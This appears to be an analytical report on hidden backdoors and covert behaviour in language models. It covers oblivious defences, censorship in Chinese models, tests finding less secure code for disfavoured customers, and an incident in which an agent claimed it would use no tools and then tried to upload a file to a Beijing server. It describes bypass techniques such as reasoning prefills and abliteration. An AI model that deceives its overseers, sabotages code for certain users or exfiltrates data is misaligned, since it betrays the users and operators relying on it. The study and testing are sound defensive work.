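*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing hands without first checking them for germs. To avoid asking the model directly about an input that an attacker may have chosen, the user asks about random inputs and uses the responses to work out the answer to the original question.

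Their simplest illustration is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, with wraparound as on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so a single attempt is wrong at most about 45% of the time. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be right.

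A similar method works for a model that should predict a number from a weighted sum of its inputs, such as a simple credit score. The user picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, gets the model's predictions for them, and extends the line to get a prediction for that input. The user repeats this and takes the median, so that a few malicious answers have little effect. The user needs no training data and never looks at the weights. However, the method magnifies small errors. In the basic version, with 100 input variables, the model's ordinary predictions must be about 2,000 times more accurate than the answer the user wants.

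Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that methods like these work when the correct answers are close to a weighted sum, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes small decision trees. The user doesn't have to trust the model's publisher, but does have to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of random examples. The user must also know that the correct answers have one of these structures, and nobody has shown that good answers to open-ended prompts do. For example, there is no obvious way to find the right fix for a security flaw by asking a model about random pieces of code and combining the replies.

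A cruder approach is to alter the input in the hope of destroying the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered inputs can block a backdoor that depends on small changes to the input. This defence fails if the attacker can make larger changes than the defender allowed for. For text, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest having a second language model correct the typos in each prompt, which would erase the trigger they designed. Correcting typos wouldn't help against the backdoor that Mada built, because its trigger was that the code came from the Linux kernel, which a user can't remove without removing the task itself.

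A defender might also try to judge each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game in which the attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on one trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender sees a function and an input, and must decide whether they are the altered function and its trigger or the original function and a random input. An efficient defence exists if the functions belong to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits, where obfuscation can hide the alteration.

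Even the positive result requires someone other than the attacker to pick the trigger at random. If the attacker picks it, the original and backdoored functions can be perfectly symmetrical, differing on one input with nothing to show which is the original. A publisher that backdoors its own model picks the trigger itself, so the defence that Christiano and colleagues guarantee does not cover this case.

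### The assurance that remains

Testing can still bound how often a model fails in ordinary use. If a company tests 3,000 prompts like those its customers send and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one such prompt in a thousand will cause the failure it tested for. This helps with accidental flaws that appear at random in normal use, but it gives little protection against anyone who can choose the prompts.

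Evidence about how the publisher trained the model can address deliberate backdoors more directly, because it doesn't require the user to recognise a backdoor in the finished weights. The white-box construction shows that a publisher could prove it ran the right algorithm on the right data and still have rigged the random numbers, so a proof of honest training has to cover those as well. It would also have to show that the data and algorithm were harmless, which is harder when the publisher chose both.

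The user can also limit the damage a backdoor could do. A model that has no means of sending email can't leak a document by email, whatever its trigger is. This protection doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor, and it works equally well against accidents. It is weakest when the user wants to use the model's output directly, as with computer code, because code that runs in a payment system needs access to the payments.

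## Political censorship found in the weights of Chinese models

Political censorship is the best-documented case of publishers shaping their models in ways they don't fully disclose. Many Chinese models refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, or answer questions about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. Researchers first saw this censorship mainly in web chatbots, where a company can filter conversations on its servers. They have since found it in downloaded weights running offline, where the publisher cannot intervene.

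Chinese law requires some of this censorship. Article 4 of the government's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

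The regulator also checks compliance. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content. Changing the training data affects a model's weights, while blocking software can run entirely outside the model.

The Measures govern services offered to the public, so a company could arguably comply by filtering its app and leaving the weights alone. Censorship in the weights is therefore at least partly the publisher's choice. Users can get only a rough idea from the law of which topics a particular model avoids and which answers its developer trained it to give. Developers also disclose little about their data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its training data.

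### Refusals, omissions and false answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They asked most of the models each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

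About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, against 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. A wrong answer can mislead a user more than a refusal does. The wrong answers disputed the question, left out the key facts or made facts up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. But models also make things up when they know little about a subject, so an error like this isn't clear evidence of censorship.

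Omissions are harder to measure. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly all of them, the reasoning contained many more words relevant to the question than the answer did. Some of that gap is expected, because reasoning models often work through material they don't need in their answers.

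Chinese models' refusals could come from regulation or from training text that censors had already cleaned. Pan and Xu's findings fit the regulatory explanation. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. However, the study is observational, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower rate.

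Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, with requests for help with lawful political activity. They varied only the cities and the name of the government, for example changing Beijing to Washington. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. General caution wouldn't explain this pattern, which resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors mainly targeted posts that could bring people together.

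The same study gives weaker support to the simpler claim that Chinese models refuse more political requests overall. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But the comparison included only eight models, and randomly shuffling the nationality labels produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time.

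### In the app or in the weights

Pan and Xu sent their questions through the developers' online interfaces, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from a filter on the server. Liu and colleagues can't separate these two causes either, although they found a China-specific gap among the open-weight models they tested.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the released weights of DeepSeek-R1 in *R1dacted*. They collected questions about China from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, discarded those that any of three Western models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% by construction. In a fairer test, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of them on 86.

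Only 2.7% of the censored answers in the main set were refusals. In the other 97.3%, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times". A tester who counted only refusals would have missed almost all the censorship. R1 did not censor when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, so the behaviour depended on the task as well as the topic.

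Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when run locally, but its official web chatbot was much stricter. Most of the censorship was in the hosted service, so self-hosting avoided it. Users can no longer safely assume this of Alibaba's models. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) ran a heavily compressed copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics card and got refusals in 23 of 27 answers about 1989.

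R1's stock answers suggest that DeepSeek deliberately trained it to censor, because ordinary web text would not obviously teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning when someone mentions Taiwan. Naseh and colleagues also showed that a few examples can teach a model to censor. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model, which then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and did about as well as before on mathematics and science tests. This doesn't show what DeepSeek did, but it makes deliberate training a plausible explanation.

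DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, and two studies reached very different conclusions about censorship in the 70-billion-weight model. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its answers to their 10,030 questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the same model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and several other sensitive subjects.

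Rager and colleagues used a program called a crawler to find topics that a model refuses to discuss. The crawler writes the opening words of the model's reasoning so that the model continues as if it were listing forbidden topics. It then makes six ordinary requests about each listed topic and records the topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half of them. It uses each forbidden topic to start another list. On a model with public training data, the crawler found 83% of the topics that the developer had trained the model to refuse. Asking that model for its forbidden topics revealed 77%, but asking DeepSeek's model did not reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

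The two results aren't directly comparable, because Naseh and colleagues measured a rate on a fixed set of questions and the crawler searched for topics where refusals were common. Still, a user who saw only the 0.15% figure might reasonably have concluded that the model was uncensored.

### Attempts to remove the censorship

The simplest way to bypass R1's censorship does not change its weights. Naseh and colleagues started the model's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, and got full answers to 97.86% of the questions it had censored. The weights evidently still contained the information, and training had taught the model not to use it.

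The American search company Perplexity tried to make the change permanent with *R1 1776*, a version of R1 trained further to remove the censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity then gathered 40,000 prompts on those topics, wrote factual answers with reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned the model on them.

On Perplexity's own test of 1,000 prompts, the original R1 censored about 85% of sensitive questions and R1 1776 censored none. The two models scored almost the same on language and mathematics tests. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, censored about 73% on Perplexity's test but only 13% on the test by Naseh and colleagues. Naseh and colleagues had chosen questions that R1 censored, and the two teams judged answers differently, so a model's censorship rate means little unless the reader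 knows which test produced it.

Naseh and colleagues confirmed that R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 questions, but they were less impressed by its accuracy. They took 600 of the questions and compared its answers with those the original R1 gave under their prompting trick. One AI judge found the original more accurate 58% of the time, and another 62.5%. AI judges make factual mistakes too, so the percentages are only suggestive, but at least one of R1 1776's uncensored answers was wrong. It described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen.

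Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 at full precision and after compression to 8 bits (quantization). Compression made the model refuse questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics that it would discuss at full precision. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the compressed copy skipped its reasoning and refused, just as DeepSeek's model did. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving customers the compressed one, a mistake it had fixed by 8 April 2025.

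A likely explanation is that Perplexity's training suppressed the old behaviour with small changes to the weights, and rounding erased enough of them to bring it back. In experiments by Dabholkar and colleagues, rounding sometimes had the opposite effect and disabled a backdoor. A test of the full-precision model may therefore not show how a compressed copy behaves.

Ko also tested abliteration, a popular method that compares a model's internal numbers on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern associated with refusing, then edits the weights to remove it. The abliterated copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next refused none of the questions about 1989 and became better at distinguishing true from false statements about the crackdown. But it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 77% in traditional Chinese characters, 98% in simplified characters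 and 80% in English. It also still used official Chinese names for the events of 1989 as if they were neutral. Ko could override the position on Taiwan with a four-sentence system prompt, but only by stating the desired view in it.

Ko is a Taiwanese legislator and judges the models by the Taiwanese government's constitutional position, which China disputes. The refusals about 1989 are stronger evidence of censorship than the answers about sovereignty, because refusing to describe a well-documented event withholds facts regardless of anyone's view of Taiwan's status.

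### Choices in Western models

Western models have political leanings too, some of which favour Beijing, and these need not be deliberate. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model, had a 91% probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when the sentence was in simplified characters, which mainland China uses. Converting the same sentence to traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, reduced this to 6%. Ko found that web pages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as pages in traditional ones, so Bolt may have absorbed the difference from its training text. NVIDIA also used some training data generated by Chinese models, but Ko couldn't tell whether that mattered. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in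 Chinese than in English.

Other behaviours look more deliberate. When Ko asked Bolt and its abliterated copy in Chinese whether they supported Taiwanese independence, the models usually answered only that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers. This answer names NVIDIA, so it probably came from the company's own training examples. Publishers also vary in how cautious they make their models about politics in general. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving factual claims critical of China, but only 70% of those with benign claims.

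*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. Most of the article concerns a test of DeepSeek's computer code, but Uren also notes answers in which Grok described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. Uren argues that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. The comparison is fair in that a publisher's interests can distort a model without government involvement. But a few absurd answers can't show whether xAI trained the flattery into Grok's weights or produced it with a system prompt, and the evidence about DeepSeek's R1 is much stronger.

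The cases also differ legally, because Chinese developers face penalties if their services break the content rules, whereas no American law requires a model to praise Musk. Flattery of one businessman is also easier to dismiss than missing facts about a massacre. But xAI compares less favourably on disclosure, since a user who has read the Chinese rules can guess many of the subjects DeepSeek will avoid, while no public rule would have led anyone to expect Grok's claims about resurrection.

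### What censorship implies about hidden backdoors

The censorship studies are evidence that a company would alter its own weights to suit a state. DeepSeek very probably did, even though this made R1 less useful to foreign customers and Perplexity publicly corrected it. But following a published law is different from obeying a secret order to sabotage users. A Chinese publisher has the same legal reasons to censor whether or not it has hidden a backdoor, so finding censorship barely changes the odds that the model contains a backdoor.

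Finding political censorship is also weak evidence of how well testers would find a backdoor, because the censorship is broad and very easy to trigger. If nine in ten questions about a topic trigger it, two questions will both miss it only 1% of the time. Millions of random prompts could easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Researchers also knew where to look from the law and an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. Rager and colleagues' crawler relies on one forbidden topic leading to others, which wouldn't help find a backdoor triggered by a single random password.

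Censorship also tends to spread beyond its target. The model that Naseh and colleagues trained to censor questions about Taiwan also censored other Chinese topics and sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Side effects like these help users notice that something is wrong. Mada's backdoor, by contrast, had no visible effect on code outside its target.

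The success of R1 1776 depended on Perplexity knowing what to remove. It could list 300 censored topics and write better answers for them. A company that suspected a backdoor but didn't know its trigger would have no such list, and couldn't check whether its retraining had worked.

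## Tests of whether Chinese models write weaker code for disfavoured customers

A security hole in a few hundred lines of working code is easier to miss than political censorship, which people usually notice when they read the answer. If training a model to follow the Chinese government's line also makes it write worse code for Tibetans or American officials, those customers could be harmed without asking a political question. Three companies have tested this by asking models to write the same software for different customers. Each reported that at least one Chinese model wrote less secure code for customers Beijing might dislike, and each sells services that would be more attractive if this were true.

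### Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong

The earliest test is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. The company tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. It ran the released weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers.

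The system prompt told R1 that it was an assistant that generates code. Most versions of the prompt also named a customer that had no bearing on the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. R1 attempted every task five times under each of 121 versions, including one with no customer, for a total of 30,250 prompts, or 250 per version. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

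R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. Western models almost always wrote the code requested for Falun Gong, but R1 refused 45% of those requests, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning.

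In a follow-up, R1 built a complete website from a longer prompt about Uyghurs. The site had a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but it never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open that page and see the users' data. The researchers repeated the request an unreported number of times, and R1's code had severe flaws every time. A similar website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

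The increase from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points in absolute terms, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. The relative increase is 43% (8.2 divided by 19), which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

Chance could account for some of this. If someone repeated the experiment with 250 new answers per version, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 3.75 points. The Tibet gap is 2.2 times this standard error. (The calculation treats all 250 answers as independent, although they include five attempts at each task.) The researchers had 120 versions to compare with the baseline, and among that many, chance alone should produce one or two increases at least as large as Tibet's. The result would be fairly convincing if they had tested only Tibet, because a gap of two or more standard errors arises by chance only about 5% of the time.

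If most of the prompts about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to worse code and most of those about American shops and drug companies didn't, the likely cause would be politics rather than chance. CrowdStrike says it found several statistically significant differences, but it doesn't publish the rate for each version or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

The grading is another possible source of error. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human grader on 91% of 85 randomly chosen answers. The 9% disagreement rate is larger than the 8.2-point gap, but grading mistakes unrelated to the customer tend to shrink a real gap. A more serious problem would be if the model graded more strictly, or less carefully, when a program contained the word "Tibet". The human check couldn't reveal this, because 85 answers across 121 versions averages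 less than one per version.

### The American government as a customer

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) examines whether Chinese models also write worse code for the US government. In May 2026, Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for American defence and civilian agencies, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. In its main example, the models built an internal website for managing user accounts, with and without being told that the code was for a US government agency.

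| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of China-related government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (China) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (China) | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | −18% | 2% |

In a press release, Booz Allen (2026) said that three of the four Chinese models produced "significantly more vulnerable code" for the US government. "Significantly" is too strong for DeepSeek's 5% increase. Kimi's code didn't get worse, and according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), it had the lowest overall vulnerability score of any model tested, including Claude. In this test, a model's nationality was a poor guide to how it performed.

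The 130% for Qwen3-Coder is a relative increase in a score, so its practical importance depends on the starting point. It could mean going from one flaw per program to 2.3, or from ten to 23. The figure may also be based on few programs. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 runs, of which the company scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The design has 2,160 combinations of five models, eight tasks, 27 customer descriptions and two languages, so there was less than one scored run for every two combinations. The company repeated key tests up to 15 times, so if the 130% comes from a single task, it may be based on about 15 programs for each customer. The text gives no group sizes, margins of error or significance tests for the figure.

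The appendix attributes the missing scores to refusals, but this is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Even on tasks chosen to be politically sensitive, the five models' refusal rates average 35%, yet 70% of all runs went unscored. Some tasks involved checking existing code instead of writing any, which may explain part of the difference. If refusals did remove most of the answers, the remaining programs might not be comparable, because a model could have refused the harder or more sensitive jobs for one customer and not for another.

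Booz Allen used a good control for the refusals themselves, pairing tasks about China with nearly identical ones about Russia, such as detecting a Chinese or a Russian hacking group. A model that refuses military work in general should refuse both. The appendix lists 20 prompts, made up of nine such pairs and two prompts about China alone. Booz Allen reports there that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That can't be true if DeepSeek refused only 8% of the China-related tasks. Still, the refusal rates for MiniMax and Qwen3-Coder are so far above Claude's that the general finding is believable.

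The evidence on code quality lacks a control like this. Booz Allen also ran prompts in which the customer was a Chinese central government agency, but it doesn't report how secure that code was. Qwen3-Coder might write longer, more elaborate programs for any government customer, with more places for mistakes. If its code for the Chinese agency was just as insecure, politics wouldn't explain the 130% figure.

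Booz Allen scored the code with automatic scanners, searches for known patterns and a language model's review. A European researcher objected that real programmers don't tell a model who the customer is. In a webinar published with *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the company's staff replied that start-ups with government contracts often do. This seems plausible, especially now that many programmers give their tools standing descriptions of a project.

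Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose and that its results are a snapshot from one experiment. It still recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. It also advertises its ability to test foreign models, so it could gain business from the policies it proposes.

### One app, built for different customers

Hirundo, a company that sells the removal of unwanted behaviour from AI models, ran a narrower experiment with better grading (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*). It had a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, which let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. The task came from BaxBench, a public test that runs each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked, so the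 result didn't depend on a language model's opinion of the code.

Hirundo had the model build 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, changing only the customer. For neutral prompts, the model built another 190 with no customer and 190 for a football fan club. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) gives the main result, that 70% of the American contractor's apps failed, compared with 59% of the Chinese contractor's.

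Luria reports two other gaps. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, apps for the American contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer. This comparison is less certain because it used only 70 apps for the contractor.

Hirundo then edited the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It reports that none of the three gaps remained and that the edited model built working apps as often as the original on ten other coding tasks. Hirundo offers the edited model for download and invites readers to book a demonstration of its services. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the original model has a political flaw and that Hirundo can remove it.

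The gap between the two contractors is 11 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. CrowdStrike's relative increase was larger, at 43%, but it meant only about eight extra vulnerable programs per hundred, compared with 11 here. Hirundo's result is also a 27% relative drop in the share of apps that survived every attack, from 41% to 30%. All these numbers are correct, so readers need the two rates behind a relative figure to interpret it.

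As Uren points out, even the better result was poor. A company that named a Chinese customer in its prompts would still get a hackable app 59 times in 100. Anyone using this model for such an app needs a thorough security review whoever the customer is, and a good review would also catch many of the extra flaws in code for disfavoured customers.

### How many apps are enough

How strong the evidence is from a gap of 70% against 59% depends on the number of apps. With 100 apps for each customer, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the gap only 1.6 standard errors, so chance could reasonably explain it. With 500 each, the gap would be about 3.7 standard errors, and chance would be very unlikely to produce it.

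With Hirundo's actual sample size of 190 each, the standard error is 4.9 points and the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. As Uren says, this is statistically significant by the usual standard for a single comparison. But the 95% range for the true gap runs from about 1 point to 21, so the data fit both a difference that hardly matters and one that should worry any American contractor.

The significance also depends on how Hirundo chose its comparisons. The three gaps it highlights involve different customers, different reference groups and two kinds of failure. Four groups of customers can be paired in six ways, so two kinds of failure give 12 possible comparisons, not counting the prompts with a security instruction. A gap of 2.3 standard errors is much weaker evidence if Hirundo picked its three comparisons after running the test than if it picked them beforehand.

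Showing that the edit closed the gap takes more data than showing that the gap existed, because it requires comparing two gaps, each with its own random error. If the two contractors' apps failed at exactly the same rate after the edit, the gap would have shrunk by 11 points, but the standard error of that change is about 7 points, so the drop would be only 1.6 standard errors. A gap singled out for being large will also tend to be smaller in a fresh test, even if nobody has edited the model. All three gaps closed, which is somewhat more persuasive than one closing, though they share some of the same apps.

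Luria claims to be the first to show that the problem is in the weights, but CrowdStrike had already run R1's raw weights, so any real effect in that test must have come from the weights too. Hirundo adds evidence that political training caused the gap, since removing that training seemed to remove the gap. Retraining another copy by the same amount on something unrelated to politics would be a useful check. If that copy's gap also closed, the political content of Hirundo's edit would not be the reason the gap closed.

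Hirundo used a single task, which removes the variation between easy and hard jobs. However, results from one kind of web service are weak evidence about code for payment systems or industrial controls. CrowdStrike's 50 tasks cover a much wider range, but its grader is less reliable.

### American models and independent repeats

A test can show that the problem is peculiar to Chinese models only if it also gives other models customers they are equally likely to disfavour. CrowdStrike compared R1 with two Western open-weight models. It published how often the Western models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt named no customer, but not when the prompt mentioned Tibet or Falun Gong. Those prompts are also not an equivalent test, because there is no obvious reason for a Western model to disfavour Tibetans. Asking it to write code for a Chinese weapons maker would be a closer match. CrowdStrike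 and Booz Allen both included the Islamic State as a customer, which Western developers presumably do train their models to avoid, but neither gives Western models' vulnerability rates for it. It therefore remains possible that American models also write worse code for customers they have been trained to disfavour.

Hirundo's experiment is a partial check on Booz Allen's, since both tested a version of Qwen3-Coder and used a football fan club as a neutral customer. In both, the model did worse for American defence or government customers. The size of the effect differed widely, but a score for flaws and a count of successful attacks needn't rise by the same percentage. Hirundo isn't a disinterested party either. The news site anoni.net, in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), had found no independent repeat of Hirundo's test by 1 November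 2026, less than two weeks after publication, and no response from the Qwen team. The four Chinese developers in Booz Allen's test didn't respond to Fox News's requests for comment.

There is little evidence on newer models. CrowdStrike tested a model released in January 2025. Booz Allen's 5% figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro concerns an American agency, not Tibet, so it may not mean that DeepSeek's later models have less of a problem. Booz Allen also ran prompts about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong on V4-Pro, so it may already have the data to check CrowdStrike's result on a newer model. However, it reports only that some such topics led to "noticeably more vulnerable code", without giving figures for each model. Its staff acknowledged in the webinar that the developers had released many new versions since the test.

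An independent repeat wouldn't be difficult, because anyone can download these weights. A team that retested every customer in CrowdStrike's study would need about 1,000 answers per customer, four times the original number, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true gap of 8.2 points after correcting for 120 comparisons. If the team committed in advance to comparing only the Tibet prompt with the baseline, about 400 answers for each would be enough. It could also remove the customer's name from the code before grading.

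## The Qwen upload attempt and the difficulty of inferring intent

Repeating the code tests could show whether models write weaker code for some customers, but not why. An incident in October 2026 raised the same problem. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported that an open-weight model from Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. The argument that followed was mostly about whether Alibaba had intended this.

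### What the model did

On Friday 23 October, Cohere was running a routine security evaluation of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in which Fogel and colleagues had planted their backdoor. The model was acting as an agent that could run commands on a computer, and its task was to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, then took an inventory of the machine and tried to upload a test file to an online storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.

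The file contained only short placeholder text. The upload failed because Cohere had put the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports Cohere's warning that the request could have reached the server from a developer's laptop or any other system with normal network access.

That warning limits the usual argument for self-hosting an agent, because a company's data stays in-house only if the company also controls where the agent can send data.

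CNA reports that Cohere saw the behaviour less than once per 100,000 actions, and estimated that agents taking 10 million actions a week might make up to 100 attempts. This projection assumes that everyday work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did. The rate is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the behaviour occurs rarely in all kinds of work or often in one unusual situation.

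### The half-written commands

To find out what had caused the attempt, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. The Indian Express reports that the model filled in web addresses, some of which belonged to Alibaba's servers in China. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs unprompted.

The objection is correct, because an unprompted upload takes two steps:

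probability of an upload to an Alibaba address = probability of starting an upload × probability of choosing an Alibaba address once started

Cohere carried out the first step itself, so the follow-up provides evidence only about the second. A model might choose an Alibaba address half the time and still almost never start an upload. However, Cohere says the original attempt happened without this help, so the objection doesn't account for that attempt.

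When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces, which record what the model wrote and did at each step, along with a script for reproducing the behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that one early sceptic who read the traces found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

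Waiting for the behaviour to recur would be slow. Even if it happened once in every 100,000 actions, a researcher would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Restarting the model many times from the point just before the upload would be much quicker. If the model tried to upload again in most restarts, something in that situation would be triggering the attempts.

### Cohere's caution and its interests

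The critics had an innocent explanation. Developers train agents by giving them tasks in thousands of simulated computer environments and rewarding them for success. If Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on its own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default.

Cohere offered two explanations for the upload attempt in its blog post, a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate "call home" mechanism, and said that nobody outside the lab that trained the model could say which was right. Ivan Zhang, a Cohere co-founder, said that his company's models had found unintended ways to earn rewards and had become creative about escaping their sandboxes. He found it "really hard to assign intention or motivation."

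Cohere has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells models to governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and would benefit if they became warier of free Chinese alternatives. When it released its open-weight model Command A+ in May 2026, it presented itself as a secure alternative while open-source AI was becoming concentrated in China, according to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*.

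On the other hand, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley's defence of open AI models* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Cohere backed a public defence of open-weight systems that July. Cohere is therefore unlikely to oppose open weights in general, but it still has a conflict of interest, because its own open weights compete with Qwen. The traces Cohere released are a better reason to take the report seriously, because critics could check them.

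The first reports included no explanation from Alibaba, which knows the most about the model's training, because the company was not available for comment outside business hours.

### Four explanations for a suspicious behaviour

Outsiders may be unable to prove what a publisher intended, but they can ask which explanation best fits what they observe. A suspicious behaviour could be a deliberate implant, a side effect of training the model to follow a political line, another side effect of training, or chance. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

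| Explanation | Frequency | Specificity | Benefit to the publisher | Earlier checkpoints | Models from other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate implant | High when the trigger is present, near zero otherwise | A narrow trigger and a consistent effect | Clear, such as useful data or a known security hole | Absent until the publisher adds it | Absent, unless derived from this model |
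| Side effect of political alignment | Somewhat raised on sensitive subjects | Broad, across many groups the state dislikes | None, and possibly lost customers | Absent before the political training | Absent for these groups, but possible for groups their own developers disfavour |
| Training artefact | Low overall, higher in settings that resemble training | Tied to details of the training data or environments | Accidental, if any | Grows as the relevant training proceeds | Similar habits with different details |
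| Chance | A one-off, or a gap that shrinks with more tests | No stable pattern | None on average | Comes and goes | About as common |

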